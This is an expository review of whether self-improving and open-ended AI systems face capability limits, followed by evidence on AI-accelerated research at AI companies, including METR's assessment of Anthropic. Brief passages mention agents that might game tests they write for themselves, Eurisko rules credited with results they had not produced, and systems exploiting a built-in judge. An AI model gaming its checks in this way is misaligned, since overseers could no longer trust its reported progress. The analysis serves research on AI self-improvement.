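The environment helps the organism get past its own limit, but the two together still have a limit. Suppose the environment is another ten-cell row with a fixed rule. The organism has 1,024 states and 256 possible rules, and the environment has 1,024 states, so the pair has about 268 million possible combinations. If nothing else influences the pair, it must start repeating within that many steps. The definition also doesn't measure what the organism can do and, as Adams and colleagues point out, doesn't require its states to become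 more complex over time.

### Systems with unlimited memory

Hernández-Orozco, Hernández-Quiroz and Zenil (2016), in *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution and Emergence*, drop the assumption of finitely many states and ask whether complexity can keep growing in deterministic programs with unlimited memory. Requiring only that complexity always exceeds its earlier level at some later time is too weak, because a program that counts 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on would qualify. They therefore define strong open-ended evolution, in which complexity also may not fall significantly.

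They also need a measure that does not reward randomness. A million random digits take a long description but have no structure. One measure they use is sophistication, which splits an object's shortest description into a program that captures the structure and leftover data that has none, and counts only the length of the program.

Their main result is that sophistication cannot grow stably if an algorithm can work out when the system will be adapted to its environment. Such an algorithm gives a short description of the *i*-th adapted state, consisting of one fixed program plus the number *i*. When *i* has no pattern, it counts only as data, not as structure, so the state's sophistication is at most about the length of the program. There are infinitely many patternless numbers, so sophistication keeps falling back to about that level. The exact bound also includes a term that grows with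 the logarithm of the logarithm of *i*, which is about 4 when *i* is a million and about 8 when *i* is 10¹⁰⁰.

Strong open-ended evolution is therefore possible only if no algorithm can pick out the adapted states in advance, even with complete knowledge of the rules. Hernández-Orozco and colleagues give one example, a system first proposed by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin. But this kind of unpredictability is necessary, not sufficient, for growing complexity. The result also assumes unlimited memory, so it does not apply directly to any real computer.

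Complexity in this sense is also a poor guide to capability. Hernández-Orozco and colleagues show that the shortest description of a closed system's state grows only as fast as the description of the time *t*. After 10¹⁸ steps, that is about 60 extra bits plus a small overhead, so a closed program seems to create almost nothing. Yet perfect play at chess also has a very short description, the rules plus an instruction to search every possible game, which nobody could carry out. Much of what makes a system capable is having answers that take a lot of computation to find, and description length does not measure that computation.

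### Does code escape the limit?

A common reply to the counting argument is that self-rewriting agents work in a programming language. Python is Turing-complete, so with enough time and memory it can express any computation that any computer can perform. Programs can be any length, so there are infinitely many. The Darwin Gödel Machine edits Python code, so its representation space has no obvious boundary.

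This is true, but it was equally true before the agent made its first edit, so it can't explain why later versions are better. A search also won't necessarily reach a good program just because one exists. The language model determines which edits the search is likely to try. Suppose a useful addition is 1,000 tokens long and the model gives each correct token a probability of 90%. The chance of writing exactly that addition is 0.9¹⁰⁰⁰, so it would take about 6 × 10⁴⁵ attempts on average. If the same addition can be built in ten steps of 100 tokens, and the evaluator scores each step as progress, each step takes about 38,000 attempts and the whole addition about 380,000. The odds are better in real programming, because many different programs do the same job, but a search in an unlimited language still depends on stepping stones.

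Lu (2026) proves in *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* that self-rewriting adds no new kind of computing power. For a resource *A*, such as a database, Lu defines the class of all yes-or-no problems that some program with access to *A* can solve on all inputs, however long it takes. A program that begins with *A* may rewrite its solver, its tests and the part that does the rewriting any number of times before it answers, but the problems it can solve are all still in that class.

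The proof treats the changing code as data. One ordinary program can store that data, carry out each rewrite in turn and run the final version, so it solves whatever the self-rewriting program solves. Self-revision therefore can't produce a solution to the halting problem, which is to determine for every program whether it ever stops. Calling a frozen language model doesn't enlarge the set of solvable problems either, provided the model runs deterministically with a time limit, because another program could compute the same answers. Nor does training on a fixed, finite dataset, because a program could store the data.

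Lu says explicitly that the theorem puts no ceiling on practical improvement. It only rules out self-rewriting code becoming computationally more powerful than ordinary code. In his example, an agent builds an ever longer table of answers that it can look up quickly. The range of questions it answers quickly grows forever, but its computational class never changes. Similarly, a chess program that loses to beginners and one that beats the world champion belong to the same class.

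A self-rewriting program may also be unable to tell which changes help. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) uses a theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene to build programs that can obtain and rewrite a complete description of themselves. It also proves that no general method can determine whether a rewrite is an improvement. A program can still test particular rewrites, as the Darwin Gödel Machine does.

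### The ceiling over a frozen model

A limit on value applies even when the number of possible programs is infinite. Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, from the software company OnCorps, consider an agent that keeps revising its work. Let *V* be the quality of the work, *B* the highest quality possible, and *z*ₜ the draft after round *t*. If ηₜ is the average gain in round *t*, adding up the gains gives the total improvement:

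$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\eta_t=\mathbb{E}[V(z_T)]-V(z_0)\le B-V(z_0)$$

The right-hand side does not depend on the number of rounds *T*. If no round lowers performance on average, only a limited number of rounds can gain more than a given amount, however small, so the gains must shrink towards zero. For example, if an agent starts at 20 points and the ceiling is 60, at most 40 rounds can gain a full point, and at most 400 can gain a tenth of a point.

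This limits the total improvement but not its speed. The same agent's gains could compound, at 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 points in its first five rounds, and take it to 51 before the ceiling stopped it. Shrinking gains also don't imply a ceiling. Gains of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on shrink to zero, yet their total passes 10 after about 12,000 rounds, 20 after about 270 million, and eventually any number. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues are therefore wrong in general when they write that a system whose reach expands while its gains shrink still levels off. The power law that fits the fitness of Lenski's bacteria also has shrinking gains and no ceiling.

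To apply the result to self-rewriting agents, Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues explicitly assume, without proof, that each frozen model has a ceiling, the best quality that any scaffold it can build would reach. If so, rewriting the scaffold can never take the system past that ceiling. They checked the algebra with Lean, a program that verifies proofs, but Lean cannot check whether the assumption is true of real systems.

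Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues also assume that a better scaffold can extend what a frozen model can do. In their example, an agent cannot tell whether its fixes work because one test fails unpredictably, so it writes a script that runs the test in isolation. In every later round, the agent can use the script to check fixes that it could not check before. An agent with a frozen model could therefore improve in jumps for a long time before levelling off. Developers usually reassess a model's dangerous capabilities after further training, so they recommend that audits also track changes to the scaffold.

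The assumed ceiling is plausible for a scaffold that only calls the frozen model. It is much less clear for a scaffold that can run any code, because the code could train a new model. In that case, either the weights are no longer frozen in any useful sense, or the ceiling includes whatever the new model can do and is unknown. A test score cannot exceed 100%, but the theorem gives no reason to think that a particular frozen model's ceiling is lower.

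Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues also argue that adding agents cannot raise the ceiling, because the best of several answers is no better than what the best agent could produce. This is correct for the quality of a single answer, which is how they define the ceiling, but not for a benchmark's average score. Two agents that each solve a different half of the tasks would together solve all of them, if a test can identify the right answers. Without such a test, the agents could vote, but a vote succeeds only if most of them are right. In an experiment with 30 agents (two Claude models, three kinds of feedback, and five runs of each combination), the majority failed on 23 of 55 programming tasks.

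### What a capped score hides

The proof that gains must shrink applies to any score with a maximum, even when the agent's ability is growing quickly. Suppose an agent starts at 20% on a benchmark and in each round fixes a larger share of its remaining failures than in the round before.

| Round | Share of remaining failures fixed | Gain in points | Score after the round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 24.0 | 44.0% |
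| 2 | 35% | 19.6 | 63.6% |
| 3 | 40% | 14.6 | 78.2% |
| 4 | 45% | 9.8 | 88.0% |

The agent gets better at improving in every round, yet its score gains shrink by more than half. Anyone who looked only at the score would conclude that self-improvement was running out. The share of failures fixed is also an unreliable measure, because the last few tasks may be much harder than the first ones or may have faulty tests.

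Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues ran into the same problem. They had agents revise their solutions to the 55 tasks and scored each solution by the fraction of tests it passed. With the stronger model, Claude Sonnet, the average gain fell from 0.156 in the first revision to 0.029 in the third. With the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, it fell from 0.097 to 0.033. This decline is consistent with a ceiling, but it could also arise because solved tasks add nothing to the average gain and the remaining ones are harder. The program also stopped revising each solution once it passed, so the effect of further rounds is unknown.

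They then looked at 401 real programming sessions in which people worked with AI. The amount of code changed fell by roughly a quarter from one saved change to the next. But it also fell by about 14% in 9,395 sessions from before the company's programmers used AI tools. The decline may therefore reflect how people and programs edit code, making large changes early and polishing later, rather than a fixed limit.

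A curve that flattens at 50% is better evidence of a limit than one that flattens near 100%, because there is still room to improve. Even then, the cause could be the model, the scaffold, the search rule or the tests. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues have proposed, but not run, an experiment to separate some of these causes. It would keep the model fixed and compare four scaffolds: one with no tools, one that can run tests, one that can also search the code, and one that can write new tools and keep them. Each would get many attempts at the same tasks. If a richer scaffold solves tasks that the others never solve, scaffolds can extend what a fixed model can do. If all four level off at the same set of tasks, the model is the more likely limit.

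### What could raise the ceiling

Replacing or retraining the model is the most direct way to raise the assumed ceiling, because that ceiling applies to one set of weights. In the same experiment, Sonnet solved 85% to 89% of the tasks and Haiku 44% to 49%, where "solved" meant passing at least 60% of the tests. The ranges cover different kinds of feedback, which made no detectable difference, although the experiment was too small to rule one out.

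New weights can also be worse. Models that train on the output of earlier models can lose the variety of the original data, which is called model collapse. In their paper on introspection, Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that even a small fraction of such data can cause collapse. The risk is a particular concern for a self-improving system, which would produce much of its own training data.

Better tools can extend what the system reaches without new weights, but the model has to be good enough to use them. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues cite Xue and Yang (2026), who let a model design its own improvement process as it ran. This beat human-designed pipelines with a strong model but did worse than them with a medium one.

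A system can need outside information for a simpler reason than any in computability theory. Lu proves that if two situations look identical to a system but require different answers, no rule it adopts will get both right. Suppose two drug candidates give the same results in every simulation an AI can run, but one is toxic to people. The AI cannot tell them apart by rewriting its code or generating more text from what it already knows, but a laboratory test might. This limit is more likely to matter in practice than the halting problem, and a single new measurement can sometimes remove it.

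New environments and tests raise a different limit, on how much a learner can be taught or a score can measure. Enhanced POET raised it by using an encoding that could describe far more landscapes. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues suggest that self-improving agents could likewise write harder tests for themselves, but warn that the agents might game them.

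## Theory: why endless novelty need not bring endless capability

Even if a search never ran into any of these limits and kept producing new things forever, its abilities would not necessarily keep growing. The literature often goes straight from endless novelty to endless improvement. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), a thesis on training AI agents, presents systems that generate novel and learnable challenges without end as a hoped-for route to agents capable of "continuous, boundless learning". *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games* (Schaul, 2024) describes open-ended processes as ones that "keep improving without limit", citing a paper Schaul co-wrote with Hughes and colleagues. But the definition in that paper covers only an observer's prediction errors, not improvement.

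The argument that endless novelty brings endless capability must also assume that the new results keep requiring, or keep teaching, abilities the system did not have before, because a system can produce new things forever with the same few abilities.

### New results from the same abilities

*A Definition of Open-Ended Learning Problems for Goal-Conditioned Agents* (2023) calls a process open-ended if, at any moment, something the observer considers new is still to come. Such a process must produce infinitely many distinct things. A program that prints 1, 2, 3 and so on does this, but it is no more capable at a trillion than it was at 1.

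The counter meets Hughes and colleagues' definition for some observers but not others. Suppose an observer always guesses that later numbers will equal the last one seen. The counter is novel to this observer because the errors grow the further ahead they guess, and learnable because their guess for any given later number improves as they see more of the sequence. An observer who notices the pattern makes no errors and so finds no novelty.

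A small change makes the counter meet the definition for the second observer too. Suppose the program adds either 1 or 3 at each step, with equal probability. The best forecast for *n* steps ahead is the current number plus 2*n*, and its average squared error is *n*. Later numbers are always harder to predict, and seeing more of the sequence always improves the forecast. The program therefore technically meets the definition of open-endedness, even for an observer who has read its source code. A long-running soap opera is similar. Someone who stopped watching years ago could not guess the current plot, and watching recent episodes would help, but the writers need not be getting any better.

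A population that cycles among strategies is a less artificial case. Imagine that everyone plays rock until mutants that play paper take over, followed by scissors and then rock again. Each new strategy really does beat the one before it, but after three takeovers the population is back where it started. If the takeovers follow a regular timetable, an observer soon predicts them perfectly, and the cycle fails on novelty. If a takeover has a 50% chance of happening at each step, the cycle passes. An observer who knows the rules and the current strategy has an expected error, *n* steps ahead, of

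$$\frac{2}{3}\left(1-\frac{1}{4^{n}}\right)$$

Here the observer gives each strategy a probability. The error is the sum of the squared differences between those probabilities and the outcome, which is 1 for the strategy that occurs and 0 for the others. The table compares the cycle with the random counter and with a series of coin tosses, a simple kind of random noise.

| Steps ahead | Random counter | Coin tosses | Irregular cycle |
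|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.625 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.656 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.5 | Just under 0.667 |

The error for the cycle keeps rising but never reaches two thirds, so a population with only three strategies is open-ended forever under the definition as written. Hughes and colleagues surely did not intend this. They hold that averaging deals with pure chance, which is true for coin tosses, where the error stays the same however far ahead one looks, but not when chance accumulates from step to step. They also suggest subtracting an estimate of the error due to chance, which would exclude both the random counter and the cycle if the observer can tell chance from ignorance.

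Some learning agents get a reward for reaching situations they predict badly, a simple form of curiosity. Such an agent could watch coin tosses forever because its prediction error never falls, while a maze it can learn soon stops giving reward. The definition correctly excludes random noise like this because it fails the novelty condition.

It also excludes a stream of new but equally hard puzzles. A newspaper can print a fresh crossword every day, but once a reader knows the style, next year's crosswords are no harder to predict than tomorrow's. The measures that researchers use in practice can mislead here, because the number of solved puzzles rises by one a day and an archive of solutions keeps growing, even if the solver learned everything it needed in the first month.

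### Counting only useful information

Zhu and Van Roy include the missing premise in their definition of open-endedness. They study bandits, problems in which an agent repeatedly chooses among actions with unknown payoffs. For each level of average payoff, they calculate the minimum information about the payoffs that an agent would need to reach it. They call an environment open-ended only if some agent can keep improving so that this minimum grows in proportion to time.

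Choosing among eight slot machines takes at most three bits of information, so even if a gambler learned each machine's payoff to a million decimal places, no more than three bits would help with the choice. If there are endlessly many machines with unrelated payoffs, the useful information can keep growing, but no faster than the logarithm of the number of plays. That limit is about 10 bits after 1,000 plays and 20 after a million.

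Zhu and Van Roy also construct an environment that passes their test, essentially an endless row of switches, each with a fixed, unknown effect on the payoff. The effects average −1 with a standard deviation of 1, so about 16% of the switches help. An agent that knew the effects of the first *m* switches and turned on only the good ones would gain an average of about 0.08 for each switch it knew about, so it could always gain more by learning about more switches. A standard algorithm that considers every switch at once fails because it is always too optimistic about some of them and turns on far too many. An algorithm restricted to a fixed set of switches stops improving, while one that gradually expands the set it studies keeps improving.

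Endless learning can therefore bring endless improvement in at least one mathematically possible world. But that world always has another helpful switch, and the agent can learn about each new one without relearning the others. Nobody has shown that engineering or AI research has these properties. The definition also covers only bandits, in which an action has no lasting effect on the environment.

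### Learnability and the observer's limits

Hughes and colleagues' learnability condition excludes a television that keeps switching to new kinds of noise, but it also makes open-endedness depend on what the observer can learn. Their example is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go by playing against itself. An average player would find it novel early in training, but would later be unable to learn anything from its style of play. They conclude that a system stays open-ended only while it can "educate" its observers. A system's capability could therefore keep rising after it stops being open-ended for the people watching it.

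*Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) notes that the definition is subjective for this reason, but adopts it anyway. Hughes and colleagues reply that the definition becomes objective once researchers fix an observer, because they can then measure how well that observer predicts. This is a good answer for planning an experiment, but it does not help the argument for endless capability, because a fixed observer has fixed limits.

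Go also shows what learnable novelty can miss. Researchers found strategies that beat reimplementations of AlphaZero and were simple enough for amateurs to learn. Hughes and colleagues take this as a sign that novelty and learnability "give no guarantee of coverage". A system can keep surprising experts for years and still have a weakness that a much weaker player could exploit.

### Minimum standards and rising difficulty

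A minimal criterion can exclude worthless novelty, such as robots that wander ever further from a maze, but it doesn't require any improvement beyond the minimum. Bacteria have had to survive and divide for billions of years, and a species can keep doing so without becoming more capable. Raising the criterion step by step would turn it back into an objective.

PowerPlay, a method by Schmidhuber, has a stronger criterion. It looks for the simplest task that its program cannot yet solve, along with a change that lets the program solve it without losing any earlier skill. Its list of solved tasks can therefore only grow, so the program cannot cycle or endlessly repeat tasks it can already solve.

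The tasks could still get harder very slowly. Suppose "simplest" means having the shortest description in bits. There are 2ⁿ descriptions of length *n*, so a program that learned one task at a time would have reached descriptions of only about 29 bits after a billion tasks. Progress would be much faster if each change solved thousands of tasks at once, as learning to multiply does. The criterion doesn't guarantee that, because a change passes if it solves just one more task.

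Another option is to require directly that tasks get harder, which excludes the crosswords and the three-strategy cycle. This needs a scale of difficulty, and choosing one is much like choosing an objective. Multiplying 1,000-digit numbers is harder than multiplying 10-digit ones, and a generator could keep lengthening the numbers forever. The solver would need more time and memory but no new method, and it would not learn to do any other kind of task.

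Some advocates of open-ended learning recognize this problem. *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration* (2022) warns that an open-ended process may produce a large population of specialists, each good at its own challenge. It proposes aiming for a single generalist that matches or beats every other agent in general intelligence over time. This aim is sensible, but it makes growing general ability part of the goal rather than a result of endless novelty.

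### Interestingness

A more flexible fix is to keep only interesting results. One way to do this without human judges is to reward learning progress, meaning the fall in a learner's prediction error instead of the error itself. The learner then gets no reward for coin tosses, because its error never falls, or for a crossword style it has already mastered.

Learning progress still cannot identify everything worth keeping. Cao and Yang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Representations*, argue that it measures progress only on the data and with the kind of model that the learner already has. A new concept may matter mainly for problems that nobody can yet state. They call this difficulty the verifier gap, and part of it can be made precise with their test for whether a new concept π is worth adding to a language:

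$$L(\pi)+\sum_{f\in F}L'(f)<\sum_{f\in F}L(f)$$

*L*(π) is the length of the concept's definition. *L*(*f*) and *L*′(*f*) are the lengths of the shortest solution to task *f* that a fixed-budget search can find without and with the concept. Suppose a programmer writes a 30-line tool that shortens each program that uses it from 20 lines to 12. For three tasks, the total is 66 lines with the tool and 60 without it, so the tool fails. For ten tasks, the total is 150 lines with the tool and 200 without it, so the tool passes. But if people think of the other seven tasks only because the tool exists, a judge who counts only today's tasks will reject it. Cao and Yang therefore recommend keeping some apparently useless ideas long enough to find out whether they are useful, as science does when many researchers follow their own curiosity.

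*A Compositional Framework for Open-ended Intelligence* (2026) tries to define interestingness by the system's own structure. A system makes progress if it learns a smaller and more reusable set of building blocks and can combine them in more varied and deeper ways. This would exclude the counter and the noise. But the alphabet is already such a set, and in principle anyone could assemble every book from it. To be useful, the measure must count only combinations that the system can find with a realistic amount of search, and someone still has to determine which combinations are worth finding.

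Human judgment, or a language model trained on it, can judge which new results are worth pursuing in familiar subjects. Hughes and colleagues warn that in a field as broad as mathematics, an open-ended system could still end up pursuing obscure theorems. A system may also learn to exploit a judge built into it. Computer scientist Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko could revise its own rules, including those for deciding what to pursue, and some rules came to be credited with results they had not produced. Lenat's earlier program AM had seemed to invent mathematical concepts, but he later concluded that much of its success came from how he had encoded programs, which made random changes likely to correspond to meaningful mathematics.

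### The dilemma of the judge

These repairs all leave part of the decision to a judge, which may be an observer, a scale or a model of human taste. A fixed judge can reward only what it can detect. If the judge changes, something else has to determine whether the new one is better, and the same problem arises again. Schaul describes this difficulty in terms of learning by trial and error, where feedback can correct an agent's behaviour but nothing in the process corrects the feedback.

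Iacob and colleagues anchor the judge to a fixed benchmark, which avoids drift, but they acknowledge that a benchmark alone may limit how good a judge can become. They also made reviewers stricter with AI-written papers, which corrected one known fault, but people had to recognise the fault and design the remedy.

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) shows that, in the fully general case, no judge that always reaches a decision about proposed changes to a program can accept every improvement and reject every other change. This holds even if the judge uses randomness with a limited error rate, or if the program proposing the changes cannot see the judge. If testing time and the number of proposals are limited, a judge can check everything, but its guarantee then covers only the score it measures.

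*Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (Lu, 2026) distinguishes finding acceptable solutions faster from finding them for more tasks. In 36,864 paired runs of an agent that repaired small logic programs, feedback from failed attempts reduced the number of checks the agent needed but did not change which tasks it could complete. Changing the agent's permissions made one new task possible, and Lu proves that no program could have completed it under the old permissions.

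These results don't imply that a fixed judge always sets a low ceiling. A proof checker is a fixed program, but it can verify proofs far longer and more difficult than any that exist today. Schaul's main example is a hypothetical closed system that writes mathematical statements, proves some of them, reuses the results and eventually proves the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem. The checker wouldn't prevent this, but it would also accept 1 + 1 = 2, 1 + 2 = 3 and so on forever. It guarantees that proofs are correct, but some other judge must choose what to prove.

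*NOVA* (2026) analyses how even a slightly unreliable judge becomes a serious problem as good ideas get rarer. Suppose a judge accepts every good new idea and wrongly accepts 1% of the rest. If 100 of 1,000 proposals are good, it also accepts about nine bad ones, so 92% of the accepted ideas are good. If only one in 1,000 is good, it also accepts about ten bad ones, and the share falls to 9%. A system that builds on whatever it accepts would then build mostly on bad ideas.

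### The case for expecting capability anyway

Advocates of open-ended search can accept all of this and still think the approach is worth pursuing, because their case also rests on experiments. In tests with mazes, walking robots and obstacle courses, abilities emerged through intermediate steps that a search guided by an objective would have discarded, and searches that aimed directly at the result often failed. If the alternative is a search that gets stuck, it is reasonable to accept a lot of worthless novelty.

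This is a strong argument that novelty can help capability grow, and the experiments support it. It is a weaker argument that the growth will continue, because novel results are useful stepping stones only if they lead to more capable ones. The same searches produced little of value when the space they explored allowed endless trivial differences.

The reply to the dilemma of the judge is also partly convincing. Human scientists have no perfect judge either, and their standards have improved along with their theories. Schaul suggests replacing one universal judge with many narrow games, each with a score that is easy to check, and a judge that chooses which games are worth playing. This judge can assess a game after seeing what an agent learned from it, which is easier than designing a perfect score beforehand. Experiments can also correct a judge, since a theory of materials that predicts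 the wrong melting point is wrong however interesting it seems. Experiments are the best way out of the dilemma, but relying on them makes improvement depend on their speed and cost, and they correct beliefs about the world more readily than judgments about what is worth studying.

### What the argument needs

Schaul's own paper supplies much of what the short version of the argument leaves out. He argues that an agent in a closed system, one that receives nothing from outside, can master any desired ability under three conditions:

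- its feedback is informative and stays aligned with what the outside observer wants;
- its experience covers enough of what matters;
- it has enough computing power and memory.

Good feedback doesn't make up for poor coverage, because a judge that always prefers the better of two behaviours can't reward one that the agent never tries. These conditions are demanding, and Schaul writes that no current method of training language models has feedback good enough to meet them. Endless growth would require the conditions to keep holding as the agent improved. It would also require an endless supply of tasks that call for new abilities, and an agent that keeps its old abilities while learning new ones.

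Even if all of this held, capability could still rise towards a limit. In one version of Zhu and Van Roy's switches, each attempt either succeeds or fails. An agent can keep acquiring useful information forever, but its success rate can never exceed 100%. In their formula, raising the underlying score from 4 to 6 raises the success rate only from 98.2% to 99.8%.

A limit may not matter much if it is high enough. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models capability *x* on a scale where 0 is the starting point and 1 is the furthest that AI can go. Before it adds any effect of AI speeding up AI research, progress slows with the square of the remaining distance, which gives

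$$x(t)=\frac{rt}{1+rt}$$

where *r* sets the speed. The model places human-level general AI at 0.5 and superintelligence at 0.8. If the first took 10 years, the second would take 40, and 0.9 would take 90. Progress slows throughout and never reaches 1, but it still passes the human level. These positions on the scale are assumptions, and if human-level AI were at 0.95, the same curve would take 190 years to get there. The claims about general AI therefore need a limit well above human ability, but they don't need capability without limit.

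Capability could also rise without limit, but with each gain taking more resources than the last. *NOVA* models a search in which a few discoveries are easy to make and the rest are increasingly rare, so the total resources needed grow faster than the number of discoveries. If the chance of making the *k*-th easiest discovery falls as 1/*k*², ten times as many discoveries take about a hundred times as many attempts. A system with constant resources would keep making discoveries, but less and less often. It could keep up its pace only if its resources grew quickly, or if its discoveries made later attempts use fewer resources or succeed more often.

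## Evidence from AI companies that use AI to build AI

Discoveries at AI companies might already be making later discoveries easier. Unlike the Darwin Gödel Machine, which uses a frozen model, a company retrains its models' weights, so it avoids any ceiling that a frozen model may impose. It also buys more computing power every year. People still decide what to work on, while AI helps them write code and run experiments. Faster progress could therefore come from more computing power, more staff or a new training method as well as from AI's help, and no company runs a copy of itself without AI for comparison.

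### What the companies count

The amount of code is the simplest measure. Anthropic (2026) reported in *When AI builds itself* that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but said this almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa (2026) of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, calculates that the increase still implies a researcher's output has more than doubled, assuming the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion, and the assumption is easy to doubt because engineers have less reason to keep code short when Claude writes it.

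Companies also ask their staff how much more productive AI makes them. In April 2026, Anthropic's researchers reported that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that by October, staff using the company's best unreleased model put the factor at about 12, double what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. The October figure came partly from informal Slack polls.

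These surveys are poor evidence. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive, I would radically shorten my timelines* asks Anthropic to publish the survey question and how long people spent answering it. In May 2026, METR criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and noted that people struggle to answer such questions accurately. A much lower outside estimate, made before the Mythos announcement in *My picture of the present in AI*, put the speed-up in research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic at about 1.6 times.

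Anthropic also estimates how much of its AI research Claude "leads". In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it put the share at under 1% in February and 26% in August. Claude still works under human supervision when it leads, and Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027. A rising share does not by itself show that the research is moving faster.

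OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power spent on running models to write code had grown 100-fold in six months. This is strong evidence that OpenAI finds the models useful, but it doesn't measure what the company gained from using them.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Ajeya Cotra summarises its two conditions in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Capabilities must be improving, or about to improve, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. The cause must also plausibly be AI and not an increase in computing power or other inputs.

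In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic estimated that the speed-up from AI was less than a factor of two. Markus Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) describes a private version that was less certain. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR agrees in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

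METR also published its own estimate on 5 November, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, saw test scores for unreleased models and data on training, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

The main measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale. METR's best estimate is that Anthropic's models have gained points 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. After weighing the other evidence, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3.

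METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change. Its very uncertain guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. On a simple reading, Anthropic would now be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help. Staff told METR that the models mainly assist people and do little research entirely on their own.

The estimate depends on what METR measured and how. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the benchmark figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 across different analyses of the data, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warning that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison. The index covers tasks that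 are easy to check, and Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* (2026) reports that the acceleration might not extend to "messy" tasks that are harder to define.

Readers can't check most of METR's reasoning because Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could speed up other AI developers. METR also writes that much of the removed evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's are uncertain about them. Still, an outside judgment from people who saw the evidence is better than the company's word alone.

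### Rival explanations of the doubling

A new training method could also have caused the change. In a November 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's models also began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. These models learn by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Epoch AI likewise found that three of four measures of AI capability had accelerated, apparently because of reasoning models. Coding agents were too weak in 2024 to explain OpenAI's change. Anthropic's models began to improve faster only in late 2025, so the company may have got the same benefit from reinforcement learning a year later.

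This objection has some force, and it fits the lower estimate that includes all developers. METR thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025. But it replies, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (2026; "RSI" is short for recursive self-improvement), that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted. By nostalgebraist's account, however, OpenAI's faster pace also lasted, in a roughly straight line, so a single change of method can apparently raise the rate of progress for a long time.

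Another possibility is that one unusually good model accounts for much of the change. The LessWrong user dprkay (2026) replotted METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that it also fits a jump when the Mythos models arrived, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate. The scores of the unreleased models are hard to explain by a jump alone, so on this view progress probably still sped up, but its rate less than doubled.

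None of these readings shows that improvement compounds, because a single change of pace can't show whether the pace keeps rising. Published estimates of the change have risen from at least 1.5 in Anthropic's September documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, to 1.7 for Claude Haiku 5.5, to METR's 1.9. But these are all estimates of the same change, each with newer models added, so the rise could reflect either an increasing pace or a better estimate of a constant one. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed its threshold, and she writes that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. The evidence that Anthropic has crossed the threshold is much better than the evidence that the acceleration compounds.

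### When acceleration sustains itself

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI's own progress is enough to speed up further progress with a fixed number of researchers and a fixed amount of computing power. Better algorithms make models more capable, and more capable models help find better algorithms. But each improvement tends to make the next one harder to find, so the acceleration sustains itself only if the models' help grows faster than the difficulty.

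Their condition multiplies three quantities:

$$\frac{g_A}{g_R}\times\varepsilon_{R,C}\times\varepsilon_{C,A}>1$$

Here *g*_A is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, which is how little computing power it takes to train a model of a given ability. *g*_R is the growth rate of research effort, which combines people, experiments and AI labour. The ratio *g*_A/*g*_R measures how much progress a given increase in effort produces. The term ε_{C,A} is the capability gained from better efficiency, and ε_{R,C} is the extra research effort gained from better capability.

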